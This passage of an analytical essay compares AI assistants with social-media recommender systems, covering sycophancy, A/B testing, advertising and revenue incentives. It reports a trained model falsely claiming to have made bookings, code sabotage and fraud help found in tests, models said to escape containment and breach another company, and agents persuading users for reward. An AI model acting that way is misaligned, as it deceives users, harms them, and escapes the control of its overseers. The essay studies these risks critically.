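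Independent tests also found improvement. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These results are more persuasive than OpenAI's own figures, although they concern risks to vulnerable users more than everyday flattery.

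TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes five informal tests for everyday flattery that one journalist ran in September 2026. ChatGPT mostly pushed back, but its initial position shifted with hers. It partly agreed when she claimed that social media had made people happier, and "broadly" agreed when she claimed the opposite in a new conversation. One journalist's chats prove very little, but users could easily miss sycophancy this mild.

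On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that it made more factual errors than the previous version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on OpenAI's health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and its score on mental health conversations fell from 51.73 to 48.68. If both versions' scores have the same margin of error, the mental health drop is probably too large to be chance. However, Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* notes that OpenAI designed the mental health test and used its own model to grade it.

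Nobody can tell from these figures whether less flattery caused the errors, because the update also made answers about 12% shorter. OpenAI's announcement also gave no comparative figures on flattery, so the public can't tell how much the update reduced it. OpenAI measured these losses and launched the update anyway. If it judged them acceptable in exchange for the new tone, it treated them much as Microsoft treats small losses on guardrail metrics.

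The incentive that favoured HH still exists. In November 2025, an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company's aim was "healthy engagement" and that it tracked whether people came back because that showed ChatGPT was useful. A month earlier, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, had told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. Four employees said his message linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI has described ratings as a reward signal, usage as one of the things it compares in A/B tests, and neither as its only concern, so the goal doesn't mean that it trains ChatGPT to maximize visits. But the goal does give managers a reason to favour whichever candidate people return to most.

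Arizona's attorney general made a stronger accusation in October 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, she alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI concealed features that make ChatGPT sycophantic in order to keep people, including minors, on it for as long as possible. No court has ruled on this yet. OpenAI also published a new version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Honesty is one of its five main values, but OpenAI removed most of the detailed instructions on style, and the tone is now supposed to follow each person's preferences. Honesty and following preferences could conflict when someone prefers flattery.

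### Which lessons have support

The evidence is stronger for some mechanisms than for others:

| Mechanism in recommenders | Counterpart in assistants | Evidence for assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete proxy | Users' ratings reward agreement as well as good advice | Strong: experiments with people, and OpenAI's own account |
| Short tests | Companies judge new models by early ratings and usage | Moderate for missed harm, weak for harm that builds up slowly |
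| Selection among variants | A company launches the candidate that users prefer | Good for one launch, weak for a long series |
| Metrics outweigh warnings | OpenAI launched HH despite testers' doubts | Strong, but from one case |
| Repair by changing the metric | OpenAI added sycophancy tests and promised to weight long-term satisfaction | Good for less sycophancy, unclear for side effects |
| Gradual steering of users | An assistant changes people so that they become easier to please | Mostly analogy |

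The evidence most directly supports letting qualitative warnings stop a launch, because such a rule could have prevented the harm in April 2025. But Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, calls reliance on qualitative judgements risky, since it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with a model. Bing's designers, for example, doubted the new colours, and a repeat of the A/B test confirmed that they were wrong. OpenAI could likewise have delayed HH while it measured the sycophancy its testers suspected. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

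Testing assistants for slow harm is also reasonable, although most of the evidence that short tests miss it comes from recommenders. Developers would have to follow the same people over long conversations and many weeks, and report results for vulnerable groups separately, because an average can improve while a few users get much worse advice.

The case for holdouts comes almost entirely from work on recommenders, such as Facebook's two-year test of removing quality scores. A holdout is harder to run for an assistant, because people kept on an old model would miss the new model's safety improvements as well as its flaws. A company could instead train two versions of each new model, one with the user-feedback signal and one without, and keep a random group on the version without it for a year. The difference between the groups would show how the signal affects users over time.

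There is much less evidence that assistants will gradually change their users to get better ratings. When Williams and his colleagues trained their model to consider up to ten steps of a conversation, they saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They blame unstable training and expect better methods to produce an increase. There is also little evidence that small losses build up over many launches of an assistant. The closest is Altman's remark that the last couple of updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, but a couple of updates are too few to establish a trend.

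## Where the precedent fails for general AI assistants

Companies put assistants through the same two loops as recommenders, but assistants are a different product. Some of the differences make assistants safer than a comparison with feeds suggests, and others make them more dangerous.

### Agency on purpose

Engineers who built recommenders wanted accurate predictions and ended up with optimizers, whereas companies that sell assistants want agents. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports that customers of Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, are spending more on its coding tool as agents take on longer and more complex tasks. OpenAI is promoting its Codex agent to businesses, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the prospectus that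 Anthropic published in October before selling shares to the public. He concludes that Anthropic's business plan centers on having AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this.

The claim that nobody designed a goal-pursuing agent is therefore false for assistants, although developers still don't choose every behaviour. When Williams and his colleagues trained a model on simulated users' ratings, it learned to claim it had made bookings when it hadn't, though nobody had asked it to.

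Intended agency is riskier in one respect, because a developer who wants an agent to finish long tasks will normally reward it for the finished result, and training then gives credit to every step that led there. Krueger's myopic learners mostly failed to find the incentive to influence their own future because their training ignored later results. Training on long tasks removes that protection. If a customer's doubts are preventing a purchase the agent is rewarded for completing, an agent that talks the customer out of them gets a higher reward.

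Developers who know they are building agents can look for this kind of behaviour before launch, whereas Facebook's staff discovered their metric's effect on political parties a year after the fact. Anthropic's research has found code sabotage and help with fraud in controlled tests, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). The company also warns investors that its systems' outputs could seem "coercive, deceptive, or manipulative". Companies put warnings in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic expects. The test results are better evidence that it is looking for such behaviour, though finding the behaviour doesn't remove it.

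### Writing answers instead of choosing them

X's ranking system chooses from a few thousand candidate posts, and somebody had to write each of them. An assistant has far more options. If there were just two acceptable words for each of 100 positions in an answer, the number of possible answers would be

2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰

Optimization can go much further in an assistant than in a feed, because an assistant creates content as well as selecting it. A feed can flatter someone only with material that already exists, but an assistant can praise that person's own business plan in terms that suit them. El and Zou's experiment, in which training a language model on an audience's choices usually made its writing less truthful, is probably a better guide here than any study of feeds.

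An assistant with tools can also send messages, run programs and spend money. Unlike a bad recommendation, which does nothing until the user acts on it, a bad action by the assistant may already have taken effect when the user finds out.

But the same freedom lets an assistant be more useful than any catalogue. Someone with a squeaking brake can describe the noise and get an answer about that brake, rather than another repair video. Users can also check the results of many tasks. A program that crashes is hard to mistake for one that works, although a program can pass its tests and still contain a serious bug. So the ability to compose answers seems to add more risk where users can't judge the answer, as with advice about a quarrel, than where something other than their approval determines whether the work is good.

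### Users can say what they want

A feed has to infer from users' behaviour what they want. Vendrov and Nixon noted in 2019 that Facebook let people rank particular friends' posts higher, but that almost nobody did because managing such preferences took so much effort. They suggested a recommender that people could talk to. A user would tell it about a goal, such as getting fit or spending more time with friends, and it would adjust its recommendations slightly to help.

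Assistants already work much like this, which is a real advantage because, in Kleinberg's terms, the reflective self can write the request. A user can ask for harsh criticism of a business plan and object if the answer is too kind. A viewer who keeps watching gripping videos but wishes they had stopped has no comparable way to give the ranking model that feedback.

However, users can correct only what they notice. Tow Center research described in Columbia Journalism Review found that AI systems often sound certain when they are wrong and tentative when they are right. In another study, participants used citations of outlets such as CNN as a shortcut for judging whether to trust an answer, so a false answer that cited a familiar outlet would pass their check.

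Instructions also don't help when the user asks for the wrong thing. The susceptible users in Williams's simulation wanted encouragement to take drugs, and a model that followed their wishes harmed them. Instructions make assistants safer mainly for people who know what they need and can tell whether they got it.

### Changing a weight and changing a model

When X cuts the weight on replies, the feed changes as soon as the new weight is in use. An assistant's developers apply such weights during training, so setting the weight on thumbs-up ratings to zero doesn't change a model that training has already made more flattering. The tendency is spread over a huge number of learned values, and removing it may require more training.

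This suggests that a bad assistant would be harder to fix than a bad feed, though a company can sometimes fix one quickly by restoring an earlier model. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update this way in about a day. Restoring an earlier model works less well when it shares the fault, and OpenAI found that the version it restored was also too sycophantic.

Models also don't stay in use for long. Grandhi reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter came from models it had released in the previous six months. A faulty disposition may therefore disappear with its model, unless the next round of training reproduces it. But a study that follows users for a year will often finish after the company has replaced the model being studied.

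The history of feeds is a reason not to overstate this difference. Facebook could have changed the weight on the angry reaction in an afternoon, but it took almost two years after a researcher's warning to set it to zero. Changing a weight also doesn't undo a feed's effects on people, since X users who left the ranked feed kept following the accounts they had found there. Assistants are probably still somewhat riskier in this respect, mainly when developers discover a fault late and every model they have contains it.

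### Many small harms or one large one

The harm people attribute to feeds is usually a small effect on each of very many users, such as a little more anger or a later bedtime. An agent, by contrast, can do serious damage in a single episode. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* recounts how OpenAI's models escaped containment in July 2026 and breached another company, Hugging Face.

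A/B tests are poorly suited to such harms. Suppose an agent destroys a customer's data once in 100,000 tasks, and the company tries it on 100,000 tasks before launch. The chance that the test contains no such failure is

(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 37%

If the company then runs 10 million tasks a day, it should expect about 100 failures every day. Even if one failure occurred in the test, it would barely change the average satisfaction score. Holdout groups are one of the better remedies for slow harm, but they don't help much here either, because a year is too long to wait to find out how often an agent deletes things. Developers need to run tests that provoke rare failures and limit what an agent can access.

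People who worry about advanced AI think the precedent understates the danger. Mowshowitz, one of them, objects that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. He thinks the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". If he is right, the history of feeds is a misleadingly mild example, because Facebook had years to notice its mistake and could reverse most of its changes to its formula.

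A sudden, serious failure is much easier to notice than slow harm. It has a date and identifiable victims, and engineers can often trace it to a particular system. In contrast, researchers still disagree about how feeds have affected political opinion. A company is therefore more likely to respond to the first serious failure, but a response helps little if the damage is irreversible. Assistants can also cause slow harm, because a great many people now ask them for advice.

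### How the money comes in

Social media companies live mostly on advertising. Companies that sell assistants have three main sources of income, and each rewards something different:

| Source of income | What increases it | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | More people subscribe and renew | Every extra message costs the company computing power |
| Billing by use | Customers process more text | Customers see the bill |
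| Advertising | More chances to show an ad, and more clicks and purchases | Annoyed users leave |

Unlike a feed's operator, a company that charges a flat subscription gains nothing directly from longer conversations, though it would like people to renew. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

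Business customers are more important. OpenAI now gets most of its revenue from them. At Anthropic, customers who spend more than $100,000 a year accounted for 74% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and usage-based billing accounted for 80%. Such customers have good reasons to check whether the assistant is useful, and Grandhi points out that many have no long-term contract and can cut back when a rival's model improves.

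Billing by use does create an incentive of its own, because an agent that takes unnecessary steps produces a larger bill. Suppose a wordier agent uses 20% more text for the same work, and the company's costs rise in proportion. It then earns 20% more from each customer who stays, so it comes out ahead unless more than one customer in six leaves:

1.2 × 5/6 = 1

There is no evidence that any company deliberately makes its agents do unnecessary work. But revenue can rise when a product gets worse, as Bing's did when a bug ruined its search results. A company that selected models by revenue could therefore end up with a wasteful one without anyone proposing it.

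The person who pays for the assistant may also be someone other than the person who talks to it. Suppose an airline uses an agent to answer complaints, and the agent is very good at persuading passengers not to ask for refunds. The airline is pleased and renews its contract. The passengers are in roughly the same position as users of a feed that advertisers pay for. This example is plausible, since OpenAI introduced tools in November 2026 that let companies deploy agents to deal with prospective customers.

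In December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" would replace weekly users as the company's most important measure. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called weekly users a proxy because they "require a second step to turn into revenue". In the memo, also quoted by Mint, he wrote that if the same spending could bring more users in one region or more expected revenue in another, staff should favour the revenue. The change of measure weakens one reason to keep people chatting.

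Revenue is also a proxy, at least for what users get out of the product, and Kohavi, Tang and Xu reject it as the sole criterion for A/B tests. Teams will tend to choose tests that serve a company-wide goal, even though that goal isn't the same as a test's criterion.

Whether a change looks profitable also depends on the time horizon. Brockman asked staff to plan around six months instead of two years, with exceptions for long-term bets such as drug development. Suppose a change to ChatGPT earns an extra $10 million in each of the first two quarters and then, as annoyed users leave, costs $5 million in each of the next six. After six months it has gained $20 million, but after two years it has lost $10 million. Discounting shrinks the later losses. If each quarter's money counted for 10% less than the previous quarter's, the gains and losses over the two years would roughly cancel out. Removing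 Facebook's quality scores also produced early gains followed by later losses.

### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called advertising in ChatGPT dystopian, according to The Decoder. But in January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads. It promised that ads wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would never sell conversations to advertisers, and that no ads would appear near subjects such as politics and health (Search Engine Land).

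OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, published on 31 August 2026, put the company's advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. By early December the rate was $3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. The same article cites unnamed sources who put OpenAI's total revenue at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, so ads bring in around 6% of it. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that ads were available in 89 countries by late October, but only on the free plan and the cheap Go plan.

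OpenAI earns $3 billion a year from ads, which is less than $3 for each weekly user who doesn't pay. This small sum supports the view that assistants differ from feeds, but it also leaves a lot of room for growth at a company under pressure to raise revenue. A serious argument for the ads is that they help pay for a free service that more than a billion people use.

OpenAI says it uses separate models and code to choose ads and to write answers, and that the choice of ad doesn't affect the answer. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* notes that this is the company's own description, not independent evidence. If the description is right, the separation is valuable because ad clicks don't train the model that gives the advice.

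Separating the ad system from the model doesn't cover the outer loop. Two candidate versions of ChatGPT might handle a question about running shoes differently. One answers it completely, while the other answers most of it and asks what the user's budget is, which leads to another message and another place for an ad. Neither model has any information about ads, but the second earns more. If OpenAI lets revenue influence which version it launches, advertising will shape the answers even though the two systems exchange no data. Krueger's outer loop worked the same way.

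The advertising system can itself be optimized. It draws on the current conversation and, for some users, earlier ones, and writes a short introduction connecting the ad to the discussion. Most campaigns are now billed per click or use bidding aimed at an outcome such as a purchase. The label has also become less conspicuous. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* describes how, over a few months, ads went from a shaded box with "sponsored" at the top to having no box and a label off to one side. OpenAI maintains that people shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad.

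The Decoder worries that ads in ChatGPT will follow those on Google and YouTube, which started out harmless and grew under pressure from quarterly results. Google later cut its mobile search ads, so such growth isn't inevitable. But in August OpenAI called protecting people's trust in ChatGPT its "North Star", and three months later Brockman used the same term for revenue. He was writing about the whole company rather than about ads, and the two goals are compatible as long as losing trust also loses money.

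Press Gazette goes further and calls ChatGPT's back-and-forth design the ultimate form of engagement optimization. It cites a survey in which twice as many ChatGPT users as Google AI Mode users said they usually asked a follow-up question. Like Bing's queries per session, this is ambiguous, because people ask again both when an answer interests them and when it didn't help. Enrique Cortés-Rello, an AI specialist quoted in Expansión, sees no evidence that developers designed assistants to hook people. He attributes the flattery to training on text by humans, who like to please. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o also points to users' ratings. Under either explanation, the flattery could have arisen without anyone intending it, as the precedent would lead one to expect.

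Assistants' current sources of income make them safer than feeds. That advantage will shrink if advertising becomes a much larger part of the business.

### Websites in place of creators

An assistant has no creators competing for its users' likes. Asia Times calls spreading hate on social media a form of entrepreneurship, because 10,000 followers is more attention than most people get in a lifetime. Nobody can build a following by posting the angriest messages in someone else's conversation with Claude. If Munger is right that audience feedback changes what people post more than ranking does, this difference is one of the most important ways assistants are safer than recommender systems.

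Assistants do read the web, however, and companies now write web pages to be cited by them. Suppose a shoe company publishes a page called "The ten best running shoes for bad knees", with clear headings, confident claims and its own shoe in first place. An assistant searching for an answer finds the page easy to use and repeats its advice. The user might have distrusted that advice on a page with the company's logo, but instead reads it in the assistant's neutral prose. A researcher interviewed by Columbia Journalism Review says AI models can't really tell how expert or trustworthy a source is, and flatten everything into "one equal plane".

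If such pages work, more companies will write them, and the supply of text will change as the supply of videos did. An A/B test won't detect this, because both groups' assistants search the same web. OpenAI's tools for managing a company's presence in ChatGPT give businesses a more official way to compete for a place there.

The result will likely differ from what happened on social media. A website gains from looking authoritative to a model, so it has less reason to provoke people and more reason to imitate an encyclopaedia. That should produce less anger, but it could also make commercial claims much harder to recognize.

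### Towards the experts or towards the user

Burn-Murdoch, the Financial Times's data editor, argues in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (28 March 2026) that chatbots, unlike social media, move people away from extreme positions and towards the views of experts. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), he used answers to questions about policy and society from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. All the chatbots he tested had this moderating effect. Grok nudged conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. The effect remained when the chatbots knew the user's politics.

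Burn-Murdoch also has an explanation based on incentives, which Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026) summarizes. Social media rewards attention, and platforms can blame their users for what appears there. People who pay for AI usually want facts, often for business decisions, and AI companies are accountable for their assistants' errors.

The study has serious limits. James Rosen-Birch, who criticizes it in UnHerd (2026), points out that the users were language models playing people. Burn-Murdoch also didn't measure how far a conversation changed anyone's mind. According to Rosen-Birch, he assumed it with a fixed formula:

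position afterwards = 0.8 × user's position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

An invented scale runs from −10 for the far left to +10 for the far right, with one user at each end. If the chatbot answers both from −2, they end up at −8.4 and 7.6, and the gap between them falls from 20 to 16. The formula guarantees this narrowing whenever the chatbot tells both users the same thing, even if it answers from −10. If the chatbot instead leans towards each user and answers from −6 and +6, the gap falls only to 18.4, and if it agrees with them completely, neither user moves.

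Even given this objection, the chatbots' answers were, on average, more moderate than hardline users' views, including when the chatbots knew those views. This counts against the simplest prediction from sycophancy, that an assistant will tell extremists they are right, but it doesn't show how much real people change. The comparison with social media is also uneven, because Burn-Murdoch's earlier work measured how extreme the people who post are, not how a feed affects the people who read it.

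The direction in which assistants push people isn't fixed either. LSE, the London university, describes an experiment in which chatbots trained specifically to persuade were up to 51% more convincing than others, and certain prompts made chatbots 27% more persuasive. A company or government could presumably make an assistant push people in a different direction. So far, any effect on public opinion is probably small. The Reuters Institute found that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call them their main source.

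Moving towards expert opinion is usually better than moving towards the angriest post, but it risks giving everyone the same mistake. When a feed misleads one political camp, the other camp is quick to point it out. If the leading assistants all repeat an error that most experts share, hardly anyone may be left to notice. The analysis also concerns opinions on public questions, and assistants may behave differently in private matters. Cheng and her colleagues found that assistants take users' sides in personal quarrels far more often than people do, so an assistant could easily give moderate answers about taxes and still flatter users about their marriages.

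### Whether dissatisfied customers will force corrections

Some people expect the market to solve much of this. They think a product that customers dislike isn't a stable business, and that a company optimizing a bad metric will have to replace the metric or lose to a competitor. YouTube's move away from counting views and Facebook's move away from time spent both fit this account.

Assistants seem better placed for such a correction than feeds, because people can switch assistants without bringing their friends along, and businesses can compare the results. People who spoke to The Wall Street Journal said OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed roughly flat in October and November 2026, in large part because customers were unimpressed by its new model, GPT-6.2. Those customers reacted quickly, but apparently because the model wasn't good enough. Flattery can instead make people want to keep a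 model, as the protests over GPT-4o's replacement suggest.

Customers also press companies to fix faults, but only the ones they notice. Suppose customers can see 80 of an assistant's 100 faults, and their complaints lead the company to fix 72 of them. That leaves 8 visible faults and 20 invisible ones, so the invisible share has risen from 20% to 71%. The assistant is much better, but users who have stopped seeing errors will probably also stop checking for them. Vendrov and Nixon similarly feared that partial success with recommenders might leave problems that are worse and harder to detect.

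Vendrov and Nixon were nonetheless optimistic about the market. They thought nobody had built better recommenders, despite their value, because the research was difficult and no company wanted to pay for a solution its competitors could copy. They expected heavy investment once somebody showed that it was practical and profitable, and guessed that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could make that happen three years sooner. They put the chance of a serious flaw in their reasoning at about 30%. Seven years later, platforms use surveys and quality scores, but usually only if these bring people back. The heavy investment went into assistants instead.

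A company can also decide to give up revenue. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules provided 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September 2026, or $1.7 to $2.3 billion of about $33 billion, and it cut them off in August. This could be seen as costly restraint or as a sign of how long the rule-breaking went on. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which the law requires to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Facebook had no such duty when Zuckerberg had to choose between less resharing and more interactions. However, the law leaves the balance to the directors, and nobody outside the company can yet tell what they would do if a safer model sold much worse.
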